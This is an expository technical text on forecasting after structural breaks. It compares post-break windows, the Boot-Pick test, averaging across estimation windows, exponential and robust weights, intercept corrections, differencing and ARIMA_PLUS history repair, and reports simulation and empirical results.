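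The Wald statistic W can also set the weights for combining the post-break and full-history forecasts, so the forecaster need not choose one. The best weights from Pesaran and colleagues amount to such a combination. Boot and Pick show that, in practice, the post-break forecast gets a weight of W/(1 + W) and the full-history forecast gets 1/(1 + W). In the running example, an estimated shift of 5 gives W = 4, so the forecast from the last 20 days gets 80% of the weight. In simulations with an estimated break date, this combination was more accurate than the post-break forecast alone for nearly all break sizes and dates, except for fairly large breaks late in the sample.

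*Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) describes another rule that tolerates small breaks. In its example, the level shifts by d halfway through 500 observations, and the candidate windows are the last 250 observations and all 500. The rule rejects the longer window if the squared difference between the two windows' averages exceeds a threshold. In long samples, this squared difference is close to d²/4, so the threshold determines how large the shift can be before the rule rejects the longer window.

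### When the date is unknown

When the break date is unknown, the post-break window is less attractive because it may start in the wrong place. In the running example with d = 5, dating the break 16 days too early gives an avoidable MSFE of 7.7, while dating it 16 days too late gives 25. For a break of this size, starting the window too early is safer than starting it too late.

Boot and Pick used simulations to calculate how large a shift must be before the post-break window is better on average, even when the break date is estimated. With 15% trimming, a shift four-fifths of the way through the sample must be at least 1.31 standard errors, which raises the threshold in the running example from 2.5 to 3.3. A shift only 15% of the way through must be at least 2.99 standard errors.

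Early breaks need to be larger partly because trimming tends to make the search date them too late, which discards good data. For late breaks, trimming tends to make the date too early, which adds a few old days and does little harm. Removing the old data also helps less when the break is early, because they make up only a small part of the full sample.

The test for an unknown date has three steps:

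1. For each possible break date, find by simulation the shift at which the two forecasts are equally accurate.
2. For a break of that size and date, find the value that the largest Wald statistic exceeds in 5% of samples.
3. Compute the largest Wald statistic in the actual data and compare it with the critical value for the estimated date.

For an estimated break four-fifths of the way through the sample, the critical value is 12.48, compared with 8.85 for the sup-Wald test, so the estimated shift in the running example must exceed 8.8 instead of 7.4. The procedure relies on the estimated date being close to the true one, which Boot and Pick justify by showing that breaks large enough to pass the test are usually easy to date. The test is less reliable for strongly autocorrelated series. With 120 observations and an autoregressive coefficient of 0.9, its error rate at the break-even shift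 reached 10%, twice the intended level, for breaks in the middle of the sample.

An analyst could instead estimate the shift and use the formula for the best share of old data, but that formula is very sensitive to estimation error. Suppose the true shift is 2.5, so the best window contains 13 old days. If the estimate is one standard error too high, at 5, the analyst would keep only two old days. If it is one standard error too low, at 0, the analyst would keep all 80. In Pesaran and Timmermann's simulations, windows based on estimated values generally produced slightly worse forecasts than a window containing only post-break data.

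### Breaks in US economic series

The bias-variance trade-off helps explain a result that had puzzled economists since the 1990s. In *Evidence on Structural Instability in Macroeconomic Time Series Relations* (1994), Stock and Watson studied 76 monthly US series from 1959 to 1993, using one series to help predict another in 5,700 pairs. At the 10% level, one stability test rejected constant coefficients in more than 70% of the pairs, and the sup-Wald test did so in about 60%. Yet when Stock and Watson compared sixteen forecasting models on data from 1979 onwards, models with fixed coefficients or expanding windows had the lowest MSFE in 57% of the pairs. Two-series models with gradually changing coefficients had the lowest MSFE in only 10%. Rolling windows of 120 or 240 months usually failed to beat the expanding window.

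*Do structural breaks matter when forecasting?*, Pick's short summary of the test, quotes Stock and Watson's conclusion in the published 1996 version that statistically significant changes in parameters "might be only marginally significant from a forecasting perspective". Estimation error makes this plausible. Their two-series models had 13 coefficients, six for past values of each series and one for the intercept. Estimating these from 120 months of data adds roughly 13/120, or 11%, to the MSFE even without a break, compared with about 5% for 240 months. A shorter window therefore forecasts better only if the older data cause enough bias to outweigh this difference.

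Boot and Pick applied their test to 130 monthly series from FRED-MD, a US macroeconomic and financial database. They forecast one month ahead from July 1970 to October 2015 with autoregressions that used one or six past values. They looked for breaks in the intercept and used the result of each test to choose between the post-break window and the whole rolling window. The *Online appendix* (2019) to their paper repeats the exercise with longer windows.

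| Result | One past value | Six past values |
|---|---|---|
| 120-month windows with a break, sup-Wald test | 21.9% | 11.4% |
| 120-month windows with a break, Boot-Pick test | 10.2% | 3.7% |
| Reduction in MSFE from using the Boot-Pick test, 120 months | 5.2% | 7.1% |
| Reduction in MSFE from using the Boot-Pick test, 240 months | 1.4% | 2.8% |

Breaks that matter for forecasting were thus only a third to a half as common as the breaks the sup-Wald test found. They were almost absent from price and stock-market series, but some labour-market and consumption series had one in up to 70% of the 120-month windows. From 1985 until the financial crisis, the sup-Wald test generally found many more breaks than the Boot-Pick test. Just after the crisis the two tests found similar numbers, but breaks that mattered for forecasting soon became rare again. Boot and Pick attribute the later gap to breaks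 near the start of the window. As a rolling window moves forward, a break gets closer to the window's start and matters less for the forecast, though it may remain statistically significant.

The forecast gains are averages over only those windows in which at least one of the tests found a break. In all other windows the tests lead to the same forecast, so the gain across all forecasts is much smaller. With 240-month windows the gains shrank by more than half, and for money and credit series the one-lag forecasts became 3.3% worse. The comparison is also only between two tests, so it doesn't show whether using either one gives better forecasts than ignoring breaks.

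The choice of window after a positive test may matter more than the test itself. Boot and Pick also tried a method by Inoue, Jin and Rossi that chooses the window length to reduce the MSFE. Using this window instead of the post-break window after a positive sup-Wald test lowered the MSFE by about 8%. Using the Boot-Pick test as well brought the reduction to 10% with one past value and 11% with six.

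Bauwens, Koop and colleagues (2011) found that breaks were important for forecasting in the vast majority of 60 monthly and quarterly macroeconomic series, although no single model consistently forecast best. This is less reassuring than Boot and Pick's finding but compatible with it, because Boot and Pick counted ten-year windows rather than whole series. One large break in fifty years can ruin a run of forecasts and still leave most ten-year windows without a break that matters.

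## Choosing or weighting the training window when the break date is unknown

The best window and weights depend on the date and size of the break, which an analyst can usually estimate only roughly. The analyst can use these estimates anyway, or try many windows and either choose among them based on recent forecast errors or average their forecasts.

### Five methods

Pesaran and Timmermann compare five methods. All of them require a minimum window, ideally at least two or three observations per coefficient, because a regression on very few observations can give erratic forecasts.

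1. **Post-break window.** Estimate the date of the latest break and train only on the data after it.
2. **Estimated trade-off.** Estimate the date, the coefficients on both sides of it and the two noise variances. Insert them into the formula for the MSFE and choose the share of old data that minimises it.
3. **Cross-validation.** Reserve the end of the sample as a validation block. For every possible start date, forecast each observation in the block from the data between that start date and the previous observation. Use the start date with the lowest average squared error.
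4. **Inverse-error weights.** Compute the same validation errors, but keep all the windows. Average their forecasts, weighting each by one divided by its average squared error.
5. **Equal weights.** Average the forecasts from all the windows without any validation.

Cross-validation and the two kinds of averaging work with or without an estimated break date. If there is one, they try only windows that start no later than the day after it, since a later start would discard good data from after the break. Otherwise, they try every start date that leaves enough observations.

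Suppose the sample has 100 days and the validation block is the last 25. To score a window that starts on day 41, cross-validation forecasts day 76 from days 41 to 75, then day 77 from days 41 to 76, and so on up to day 100. A short validation block makes the scores noisy, while a long one favours windows that worked well some time ago.

The block also limits how late a window can start. With a minimum window of ten days, the latest possible start is day 65. In the running example, the level shifts by d after day 80, so cross-validation always keeps at least 16 pre-break days. The shortest window it allows has an avoidable MSFE of 7.7 at d = 5 and 82 at d = 20, compared with 5 for the true post-break window in both cases.

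Inverse-error weights differ little between good and bad windows, because every squared error includes the day's own noise, which no window can remove. At d = 5, training on all 100 days gives an MSFE of 117 and training on the last 20 gives 105, so the 100-day window would get only 10% less weight.

### How the five methods performed in simulations

Pesaran and Timmermann ran 5,000 simulations of each design, with samples of 100 and 200 observations and a break 25%, 50% or 75% of the way through. The series depended on its own previous value and the previous value of a predictor. They set the minimum window to 10% of the sample and the validation block to 25%, and estimated break dates with Bai and Perron's method.

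The table gives MSFEs for samples of 100 observations, as ratios to the MSFE from training on the whole sample. An "early" break comes after observation 25 and a "late" one after observation 75. The coefficient on x rises from 1 to 1.5 in the small break and from 1 to 2 in the large one. In the last column, only the standard deviation of the noise changes, from 1 to 4.

| Method | No break | Small, early | Small, late | Large, early | Large, late | Variance only, late |
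|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-break window | 1.017 | 0.957 | 0.863 | 0.719 | 0.400 | 1.207 |
| Estimated trade-off | 1.017 | 0.960 | 0.876 | 0.723 | 0.429 | 1.191 |
| Cross-validation, estimated date | 1.006 | 0.945 | 0.877 | 0.718 | 0.564 | 1.017 |
| Cross-validation, no date | 1.032 | 0.943 | 0.828 | 0.730 | 0.559 | 1.030 |
| Inverse-error weights, estimated date | 1.001 | 0.955 | 0.910 | 0.834 | 0.767 | 1.005 |
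| Inverse-error weights, no date | 1.014 | 0.919 | 0.873 | 0.734 | 0.764 | 1.017 |
| Equal weights, estimated date | 1.002 | 0.954 | 0.880 | 0.810 | 0.661 | 1.010 |
| Equal weights, no date | 1.030 | 0.931 | 0.791 | 0.725 | 0.563 | 1.038 |

For small breaks, averaging across training windows without estimating the break date worked best, with inverse-error weights if the break was early and equal weights if it was late. After a large early break, most methods did about equally well, but after a large late one, the post-break window was clearly best. Cross-validation was narrowly best in another design, in which y's dependence on its own past weakened halfway through the sample.

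Errors in estimating the break date explain much of this pattern. For the small early break, the average estimated date was 16 instead of 25, probably because samples where the search found no break were counted as zero. The trade-off method and cross-validation with an estimated date then used 87 observations on average, although only 75 came from the new regime. For large early breaks, the average estimate was 24, so relying on the estimated date did little harm.

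For large late breaks, the estimated break date averaged 62 instead of 75, and the post-break window contained nearly 40 observations instead of 25. The extra old data did not help, since the post-break window's ratio rose from 0.369 with the true date to 0.400 with the estimated one. For the small late break, the ratio rose from 0.750 to 0.863, so misdating the break eliminated almost half of the possible gain.

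Pesaran and Timmermann also blame poor estimates of the break date for cross-validation's weak results after late breaks. The validation block seems a better explanation, because it prevented any window from starting after observation 65, ten observations before the break. Knowing the true date barely helped, leaving the ratio for the large late break at 0.559.

Using an estimated break date can even make averaging worse. Averaging then excludes windows that start after the break, so nearly all the remaining ones contain pre-break data. In the running example with d = 20, an equal average over all windows that start by day 81 has an avoidable MSFE of 143. Adding the shorter windows, down to five days, reduces it to 103.

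No method beat the full sample when only the variance changed. The post-break window did 21% worse when the noise increased late in the sample. The noisier data apparently caused the search to detect coefficient changes that had not happened, since the trade-off method's average window shrank from 98 observations without a break to 82.

In samples of 200 observations, the search dated large breaks more accurately, and the methods that rely on dates improved. With two breaks, the post-break window helped less when the second break reversed the first. It cut the MSFE by 78% when the coefficient on x went from 0 to 1 and then to 2, but by 26% when the coefficient went from 0 to 1 and back to 0. In the latter case, inverse-error weights did 5% worse than the full sample.

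Pesaran and Timmermann conclude that estimating the break date and then cross-validating is generally the more robust approach. Their own results are evidence against this for recent large breaks, where a good choice improves forecasts the most. Their simulations also held the long-run mean of y constant, so they did not test level breaks, which cause the most persistent forecast errors.

### Averaging across windows

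Level breaks are the main subject of Pesaran and Pick (2010), in *Forecast Combination across Estimation Windows*. They study the equal average over m windows,

ŷ = (ŷ₁ + ŷ₂ + … + ŷₘ) / m,

where ŷᵢ is the forecast from window i. All windows end today, and the longest covers the whole sample. They prove that after a single break in level this average is always less biased than the full-sample forecast. Its variance is usually higher, so it loses slightly if nothing has changed.

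In the running example, averaging over every window from 5 to 100 days gives an avoidable MSFE of 3.4 at d = 2.5. Training on all 100 days gives 5, and so does training on the last 20, even though choosing that window requires knowing the true break date. If there has been no break, averaging gives 1.8 and the full history gives 1.

Averaging forecasts over 96 windows requires 96 fits, which takes a lot of compute for a large model, though very little if each forecast is a plain average. In Pesaran and Pick's calculations, ten equally spaced windows do about as well. Clark and McCracken propose averaging the forecasts from one expanding and one rolling window, which requires only two fits.

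Pesaran and Pick also compared averaging with a post-break window, using Bai and Perron's method to date the break. One of their designs matches the running example, with 100 observations and a break 20 before the end. In the example's units, the MSFE from averaging was lower than that from the post-break window by 13 at d = 1, 16 at d = 4 and 11 at d = 7.5. At d = 10, one standard deviation of the noise, the post-break window was better by about 1. It did worse at d = 1 presumably because the search sometimes reported a false break and left only a few observations for training.

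The results were less impressive on real data. For weekly returns of 20 equity index futures, averaging had a root mean squared error 3% lower than that of the estimated post-break window, but an ordinary 85-week rolling window achieved the same reduction.

### Exponential weights

Averaging across windows gives recent observations more weight, because they appear in more of the windows. Exponential down-weighting does this directly. With T observations, the weight on day t is

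(1 − γ)γ^(T − t) / (1 − γ^T),

so each day counts γ times as much as the next. This is simple exponential smoothing with α = 1 − γ, adjusted for a finite sample. The best rate depends on how fast the series changes. If the level moves every day by a random step, Pesaran and colleagues show that in long samples the best γ satisfies

(standard deviation of the steps) / (standard deviation of the noise) = (1 − γ) / √γ.

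A rate of 0.95 therefore suits steps about 5% as large as the noise, or half a unit a day in the running example. The day-to-day changes of such a series follow a moving-average model whose single coefficient equals γ, so an analyst can estimate the rate by fitting that model.

Estimating the rate is worthwhile only if the level moves quickly or the series is long. Pesaran and colleagues simulated samples of 100 observations and again measured MSFE relative to equal weights on the full sample. When the true γ was 0.8, the ratio was 0.455 with an estimated rate and 0.557 with a rate fixed at 0.95. When the true γ was 0.95, the ratio was 0.995 with an estimated rate and 0.956 with the correct fixed rate.

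Giraitis, Kapetanios and Price (2013) proposed tuning the forgetting rate by cross-validation, which means trying several rates on past data and keeping the one with the smallest forecast errors. Inoue, Jin and Rossi (2014), in *Rolling Window Selection for Out-of-Sample Forecasting with Time-Varying Parameters*, note that this work deals with models without predictors. Tuning also takes time to react to a sudden break, since the errors that favour faster forgetting appear only after it happens.

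### Optimal and robust weights

Exponential weights fade smoothly, but the optimal weights after one abrupt break take only two values. Let q be the share of the sample before the break, and let λ = d/σ be the shift divided by the standard deviation of the noise. Pesaran and colleagues derive

weight on each old day = (1/T) / [1 + Tq(1 − q)λ²],

weight on each new day = (1 + Tqλ²) × weight on each old day.

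The avoidable MSFE is then σ² times the weight on a single new day.

At d = 2.5 in the running example, an equal average of the full-history and post-break forecasts produces the optimal weights and reaches the minimum avoidable MSFE of 3.0. Each old day gets a weight of 0.5% (half of 1%), and each new day gets 3% (half of 1% plus half of 5%). A forecaster needs the break date to compute this average, and would also need the break's size to know that equal weights on the two forecasts are best.

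When the break date is unknown, Pesaran and colleagues average the optimal weights over all possible dates, treating each as equally probable. In long samples the size of the break then hardly matters, and the weight on day t of T is roughly proportional to −ln(1 − t/T). For 100 days, these "robust" weights are 4.5% for today, 1.6% for day 80 and 0.7% for day 50. Averaging across all windows gives nearly the same weights, because the j-th most recent day appears in every window of at least j days and so gets a weight of about ln(T/j)/T.

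The table shows the avoidable MSFE of each scheme in the running example.

| Weighting | d = 0 | d = 2.5 | d = 5 | d = 10 | d = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 days | 1 | 5 | 17 | 65 | 257 |
| Last 20 days (true date) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Equal average of these two forecasts | 2 | 3.0 | 6 | 18 | 66 |
| Average over windows of 5 to 100 days | 1.8 | 3.4 | 8.1 | 27 | 103 |
| Robust weights | 1.9 | 3.4 | 7.7 | 25 | 94 |
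| Exponential, γ = 0.99 | 1.1 | 4.3 | 14 | 52 | 204 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.95 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 5.7 | 15 | 53 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.90 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 6.7 | 11 |

Exponential weights with γ = 0.90 raise the total MSFE here from 101 to about 105 if nothing has changed, and lower it from 357 to 111 after a shift of 20. The increase when nothing has changed is greater in larger models. At this rate, the weighted average is about as noisy as an equally weighted average over 19 days, which is too little data for a regression with 13 coefficients.

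Even rough knowledge of the date helps after a large break. If an analyst knows only that the break came in the last quarter of the sample, robust weights can be restricted to that period. They then give no weight to data before day 75, and their avoidable MSFE is about 7 for every shift in the table.

Pesaran and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations to see how these schemes compare when the optimal weights depend on estimates. In samples of 100 with a break after observation 90, the ratios to the full-sample MSFE were:

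| Method | Shift of 0.5σ | Shift of 1σ | Shift of 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal weights, date and size known | 0.875 | 0.592 | 0.257 |
| Optimal weights, date and size estimated | 1.014 | 0.737 | 0.263 |
| Post-break window, date estimated | 1.030 | 0.747 | 0.262 |
| Robust weights, last quarter | 0.901 | 0.705 | 0.480 |
| Robust weights, whole sample | 0.931 | 0.805 | 0.662 |
| Average across windows | 0.940 | 0.831 | 0.706 |
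| Exponential, γ = 0.95 | 0.916 | 0.759 | 0.579 |

Estimated optimal weights were hardly better than the estimated post-break window, despite their more refined theory. For the smallest shift, both methods did worse than ignoring the break. Once the shift reached two standard deviations, both almost matched the optimal weights computed with the break's date and size known.

### Windows for gradual change

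If the process changes a little every day, there is no break date to estimate, but a long window still contains outdated data. Suppose the level rises by g a day. The average of the last R days lags tomorrow's level by g(R + 1)/2, so the avoidable MSFE is

σ²/R + g²(R + 1)²/4.

Avoidable MSFE is lowest when the window length R, in days, is near the solution of R³ = 2σ²/g², where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and g is the daily rise in the mean. With σ = 10 and g = 0.2, the best window is 17 days and its avoidable MSFE is 9.1, compared with 103 for a 100-day window.

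Inoue and colleagues generalise this result to regressions whose coefficients are smooth functions of time. They show that the best window grows in proportion to T^(2/3) when the same overall change is spread over a longer sample. In the example, if the rise of 20 were spread over 800 days instead of 100, the best window would be 68 days instead of 17, which is half as large a share of the sample.

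The constant of proportionality depends on the unknown speed of change, so Inoue and colleagues choose the window from the data:

1. Test whether the coefficients are constant. If the test does not reject this, use the whole sample.
2. Otherwise, choose a long pilot window by cross-validation without a break date.
3. Within the pilot window, fit a regression whose coefficients change linearly with time, and use their values for today to make a reference forecast.
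4. Make an ordinary forecast from each candidate window, and choose the window whose forecast is closest to the reference.

The reference regression accounts for the trend in the coefficients, so it is less biased than an ordinary regression on the same data. In large samples, the chosen window does as well as the best one available. This result requires the pilot window to be much longer than the final one, which is difficult with 100 observations. In the paper's simulations, the shortest candidate window for that sample size was about 32 observations, longer than the new regime in the running example.

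Inoue and colleagues tested the method on 22 simulated processes, with 5,000 runs for each. It did very well when coefficients changed smoothly, and its gains over existing methods were larger in larger samples. After abrupt breaks, its accuracy was usually close to that of the best existing method, even when the break came 95% of the way through the sample. With constant coefficients it lost a little accuracy, because the test in step 1 wrongly rejects constancy in 5% of samples. The method also covers forecasts more than one step ahead.

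For US output growth from 1984 to 2014, the selected windows often gave more accurate forecasts than a fixed window of 40 quarters, reducing root mean squared error by 1.3% to 7.7%. They rarely improved short-term inflation forecasts, where the coefficients appeared more stable. They also did less well in the 2007–09 recession, and Inoue and colleagues suggest that an outlier may be the reason.

### An extension to factor models

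Macroeconomic forecasters often use a few common factors, usually extracted by principal components from a hundred or more series, as predictors. The choice of window affects both the factors and the forecasting regression. Djogbenou (2026), in *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities*, extends the method of Inoue and colleagues to this case. The procedure extracts factors from a pilot window, fits each series' dependence on them as a linear function of time, and uses that fit to correct today's factor values before making the reference forecast. For every candidate window, it extracts the factors again, refits the regression and compares the new forecast with the reference.

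Djogbenou simulated 1,000 panels for each design. The table gives the root mean squared error relative to the full sample, for 100 series with 100 observations each.

| Window selection | No change | Abrupt break halfway | Smooth change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method, treating the factors as observed | 1.01 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Djogbenou's method | 1.02 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Selection using the true coefficients and factors | 0.98 | 0.44 | 0.56 |

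Allowing for the estimated factors closes most of the gap to the ideal selection. The full sample was an easy benchmark to beat, however. In the abrupt design, the intercept jumped from 1 to 5 and the coefficient on the factor from 1 to 3, with noise of standard deviation 1. The theory covers only smooth change, so only the simulations support the good result after an abrupt break.

### An adaptive window for financial risk

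Banks need forecasts of rare losses as well as averages. The 95% value-at-risk is the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only 5% of days. A window that is too long may mix a calm period with a crisis, but one that is too short contains few extreme losses. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* looks for the longest window that is still compatible with recent data:

1. Take a candidate window of k days and a shorter one of i days. Estimate the risk from each.
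2. Score both estimates on the last i days, using a loss function suited to value-at-risk. The shorter window always scores at least as well, since those are the days it was fitted to.
3. Resample the i days with replacement many times and re-estimate the risk each time. Score these estimates on the original i days to see how much worse an estimate can look through sampling error alone.
4. Reject the longer window if its score is worse than, say, 90% of the resampled ones.
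5. Repeat for all shorter windows, and use the longest candidate that passes every comparison.

If the data are autocorrelated, step 3 resamples blocks of consecutive days instead of single days.

For a plain average in the running example, the method rejects the 100-day window if its average differs from the 20-day average by more than about 3.7. This happens about 56% of the time at d = 5 and almost always at d = 20. The 90% level applies to each comparison separately. A candidate window that must pass many comparisons is more likely to fail one by chance, so the method can discard useful history.

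The paper's simulations had 2,000 observations each. In one design, the mean rose by two standard deviations of the noise halfway through the series. The average squared error of the value-at-risk forecasts was 0.019 for the adaptive window, 0.028 for a 250-day rolling window and 0.125 for the full history. An earlier adaptive method with a fixed formula for the threshold had an error of 0.072, worse than the 250-day window.

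On the scoring loss function, the adaptive window beat the 250-day window by only 3% in that design, but by 14% in a design with two shifts in the mean, the first of the same size and the second twice as large. The simulations included no fixed window shorter than 250 days, and every regime lasted at least 600 days, so they provide little evidence about a business whose sales pattern changes every few months.

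### Matching the method to the situation

When a level shift is larger than about one standard deviation of the noise, estimating the break date and dropping the data before it usually works. For smaller shifts, averaging forecasts from different training windows is safer.

| Situation | Suitable choice | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| No sign of a break, or a change only in variance | Full history, with the noise level estimated from recent data | A small break goes unnoticed |
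| Large break | Post-break window with an estimated date | A wrong date, especially near the end of the sample |
| Small break, date known | Equal average of the full-history and post-break forecasts | Too much old data if the break is larger than expected |
| Small or doubtful break, date unknown | Equal average over about ten windows | Slow recovery from a large break |
| Break known to be recent, exact date unknown | Robust weights limited to the recent period | Too little data for a model with many coefficients |
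| Level that keeps drifting | Exponential weights, with an estimated rate if the series is long | A badly chosen rate |
| Regression coefficients that change gradually | Window selection by Inoue and colleagues | Too few observations for the pilot window |
| Many series summarised by factors | Djogbenou's extension | Little evidence outside simulations |
| Value-at-risk with long daily records | Adaptive window test | Useful history discarded by chance |

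## Adapting a forecaster without retraining it from scratch

Refitting re-estimates every parameter of a forecaster, including those the break did not affect. If only the level has shifted, changing one number may be enough, and that number can be estimated from a few days of new data.

### New inputs, old parameters

The smallest response is to give the model the newest observations without changing its learned parameters. In MLForecast, a software library from Nixtla, the update() function does this by appending new values to each series and recalculating the lagged values, rolling averages and calendar features the model uses as inputs. Nixtla says this takes seconds or minutes, even for many series, whereas full retraining on a large dataset can take hours.

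When a forecaster keeps its old parameters, they determine how much of a shift new inputs can correct. An autoregression corrects a share φ of the shift, where φ is its coefficient on the previous value. The forecaster in the running example (80 days at level 100, then 20 at 100 + d, with noise of standard deviation 10) corrects none of it, because it predicts the average of its training data and takes no recent values as inputs.

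New inputs don't help either if the relationship between the inputs and the target has changed. Nixtla gives the example of import tariffs that make products more expensive and shoppers less sensitive to discounts. A model with the old parameters would keep overestimating the effect of each discount.

### Intercept correction

An intercept correction adds a recent forecast error to the next forecast, to put it "back on track", in the words of *Seeing into the Future*. Suppose the forecaster in the running example still predicts 100, the level before the break. Today's error is d + εₜ, where εₜ is today's noise. The corrected forecast is therefore 100 + d + εₜ, and tomorrow's error will be

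(100 + d + εₜ₊₁) − (100 + d + εₜ) = εₜ₊₁ − εₜ.

The shift cancels out, whatever its size, but the error now contains two days' noise, so its variance is 200 instead of 100. *postshock* (2026) traces this trade-off to Clements and Hendry, who showed in 1996 that intercept corrections can reduce bias while increasing error variance.

Adding only part of the last error, or the average of several errors, to the forecast increases its variance less than adding the whole last error. The table gives the MSFE in the running example, ignoring the small sampling error in the estimate of the old level.

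| Correction | d = 0 | d = 5 | d = 10 | d = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 125 | 200 | 500 |
| Half of the last error | 125 | 131 | 150 | 225 |
| All of the last error | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Average of the last 5 errors, all after the break | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |

Adding all of the last error to the next forecast improves it only if the shift, d, is larger than the standard deviation of the noise, σ. The best fraction of the error to add is d²/(d² + σ²). With σ = 10, that is one-fifth at d = 5 and four-fifths at d = 20. Adding the average of the last five errors works as well as adding the best fraction of the last error at d = 5, and better for larger shifts, but only from the fifth day after the break. Before then, some of the five errors predate the break, so the correction is too small.

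For a forecaster that predicts a plain average, adding the mean of the last k errors gives exactly the same forecast as refitting on a rolling window of k days. The correction has an advantage in larger models. A regression with 13 coefficients needs a long window to estimate them all, but the correction re-estimates only the level and keeps the other 12 coefficients from the full history.

A correction also passes on whatever was unusual about the last observation. If today's value is 150 because of a recording mistake, the fully corrected forecast for tomorrow is 150 too. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) found this problem in averaged forecasts of economic indicators. The extreme values of the COVID-19 period spread into later forecasts, so the best fraction of the correction to add was zero when the evaluation included 2020–2022. Correction helped in every period once those years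 were excluded.

This kind of correction requires at least one forecast error from after the break. *Who Saw It Coming?* (2026) instead uses errors from an earlier episode. It takes inflation forecasts made in December 2020 for the next 12 months and adds the errors that a model of the same type made over the 12 months from February 1978. Since the choice of episode is somewhat arbitrary, a second version averages the errors over many starting dates. The R package *postshock* takes its adjustment from "donor" series after a shock. With either method, someone has to judge which past episode or other series resembles the present one.

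### Differenced forecasts

Clements, Hendry and Castle have also studied "robust" forecasts, which remove the old mean from the model altogether. Take an autoregression with mean μ,

yₜ₊₁ = μ + φ(yₜ − μ) + εₜ₊₁,

and subtract the same equation for the day before:

yₜ₊₁ − yₜ = φ(yₜ − yₜ₋₁) + εₜ₊₁ − εₜ.

The resulting forecast, yₜ + φ(yₜ − yₜ₋₁), no longer includes the mean, so an outdated estimate of the mean cannot affect it. After a shift in the mean, the forecast is unbiased as soon as one post-break value is available, even if the series takes weeks to settle at its new level.

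This forecast equals the ordinary autoregressive forecast plus its latest error, so it takes the same amount of computation. When nothing has changed, its error variance is twice that of the ordinary forecast. If φ is zero, it repeats the last value.

Differencing twice also removes an outdated trend. The forecast becomes yₜ + (yₜ − yₜ₋₁), which extends the latest change by another day. In the running example, its MSFE would be 600, six times the variance of the noise. Double differencing suits smooth series with large changes in trend, but it would be a very poor choice for a noisy daily sales series.

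In *Robust approaches to forecasting*, Castle, Clements and Hendry derive the biases and variances of forecasts that rely on the latest value under several problems at the forecast origin, including measurement errors, one-off impulses and unexpected level shifts. These problems matter because such forecasts need the latest value to be right.

The effect of correcting forecasts with a model's recent errors depends heavily on those errors. In *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes*, Kim, Byun and colleagues (2026) added the average of the last 200 errors to forecasts from models they left unchanged. On seven public benchmark datasets with four models each, this never reduced the mean squared error and raised it by more than 13% on average. They then applied the same correction to the day-ahead electricity load forecasts that European grid operators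 publish for seven zones. It helped in six zones and lowered the mean squared error by 18% on average, and by over 70% in Hungary.

Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to a slowly moving bias in the operators' forecasts, which the benchmark forecasts lacked. In Denmark, where the published forecast was already the most accurate of the seven, the correction raised the error by 23%. It is therefore sensible to check first whether recent errors have kept the same sign, although d = 5 in the running example would be hard to recognise that way.

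### Adjusting the history

Another option is to repair the training data so that an ordinary model can use all of them. ARIMA_PLUS, the forecasting tool in Google's BigQuery database, does this automatically. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *ARIMA_PLUS*, describe the procedure:

1. From every date, make a short forecast using only earlier data and add up its errors over the next m points. An unusually large total marks the possible start of a change.
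2. Do the same on the reversed series to find possible ends, and pair starts with ends to form change periods.
3. Treat the values inside each change period as missing. Fit a straight line to the stable stretch on either side, and use a Chow test to check whether the lines differ.
4. If they do, subtract the difference in intercept and slope from the older data, so that they line up with the recent data. Fill the gap by interpolation.
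5. Fit an ARIMA model, which predicts from past values and past errors after any differencing, to the repaired series.

In the running example with d = 20, a pure level adjustment would raise the first 80 days by the estimated shift. The average of all 100 repaired values then equals the average of the last 20 days, so the estimate of the new level is no better than one from a post-break window. But the older data can still help estimate other parameters, such as the autocorrelation. A model fitted as if all 100 values were real observations will understate the standard error of the level, giving 1.0 instead of 2.2.

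Adjusting the slope is riskier. In the running example, a slope estimated from 20 days has a standard error of 0.39 a day. Extending that slope backwards over the 80 older days can make a flat history look like a trend. If the model then extrapolates the trend, an error of 0.39 a day grows to about 12 after 30 days, which is more than the daily noise.

ARIMA_PLUS removes isolated spikes before it detects steps. To identify them, it smooths the series once forwards and once backwards. A spike lies on the same side of both smoothed curves, while a value next to a step lies above one and below the other. Near the end of the series only the forward curve is usable, so the method can misclassify the first days after a new break as spikes and smooth them away. Cheng and colleagues report processing 100 million series in an hour and a half, and at that scale nobody will notice individual errors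 of this kind.

### Terms for a known event

When the analyst knows what happened and when, the model can include the event directly. The simplest intervention term is a step variable, equal to 0 before the event and 1 afterwards, whose coefficient measures the shift. A step assumes that the whole change happens at once. For gradual changes, a logistic gate can replace it:

w(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ(t − τ))).

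The gate rises from 0 to 1, with its midpoint at τ and its speed set by κ. It takes 4.4/κ periods to go from 10% to 90%, or about 15 periods for κ = 0.3 and 1.5 for κ = 3.

*Directional-Shift Dirichlet ARMA Models for Compositional Time Series with Structural Break Intervention* (Katz, 2026) applies a rescaled gate of this kind to Airbnb data from the COVID-19 period. The data are shares that add up to one, such as the shares of fees by lead time. The comparison model has fixed effects for separate periods.

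For lead times, where the change was lasting and went in one direction, the gate model's 80% intervals contained the outcome 79.6% of the time, against 66.1% for the comparison model. The two models' point forecasts were about equally accurate. The gate model lost its advantage for lengths of stay, which partly returned to their old pattern, because its gate can only rise and so cannot describe a partial reversal. Its intervals contained 85.7% of outcomes, against 83.0% for the comparison model, and its point forecasts were worse in the region with the strongest return.

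Step variables can also make forecasts worse if the event changed the dynamics of the series. Suppose each value equals 50 plus half the previous one, so the long-run mean is 50/(1 − 0.5) = 100. If the coefficient on the previous value rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the mean rises to 125, although the intercept is still 50. A step variable can reproduce this rise in past data while leaving the model with the wrong coefficient.

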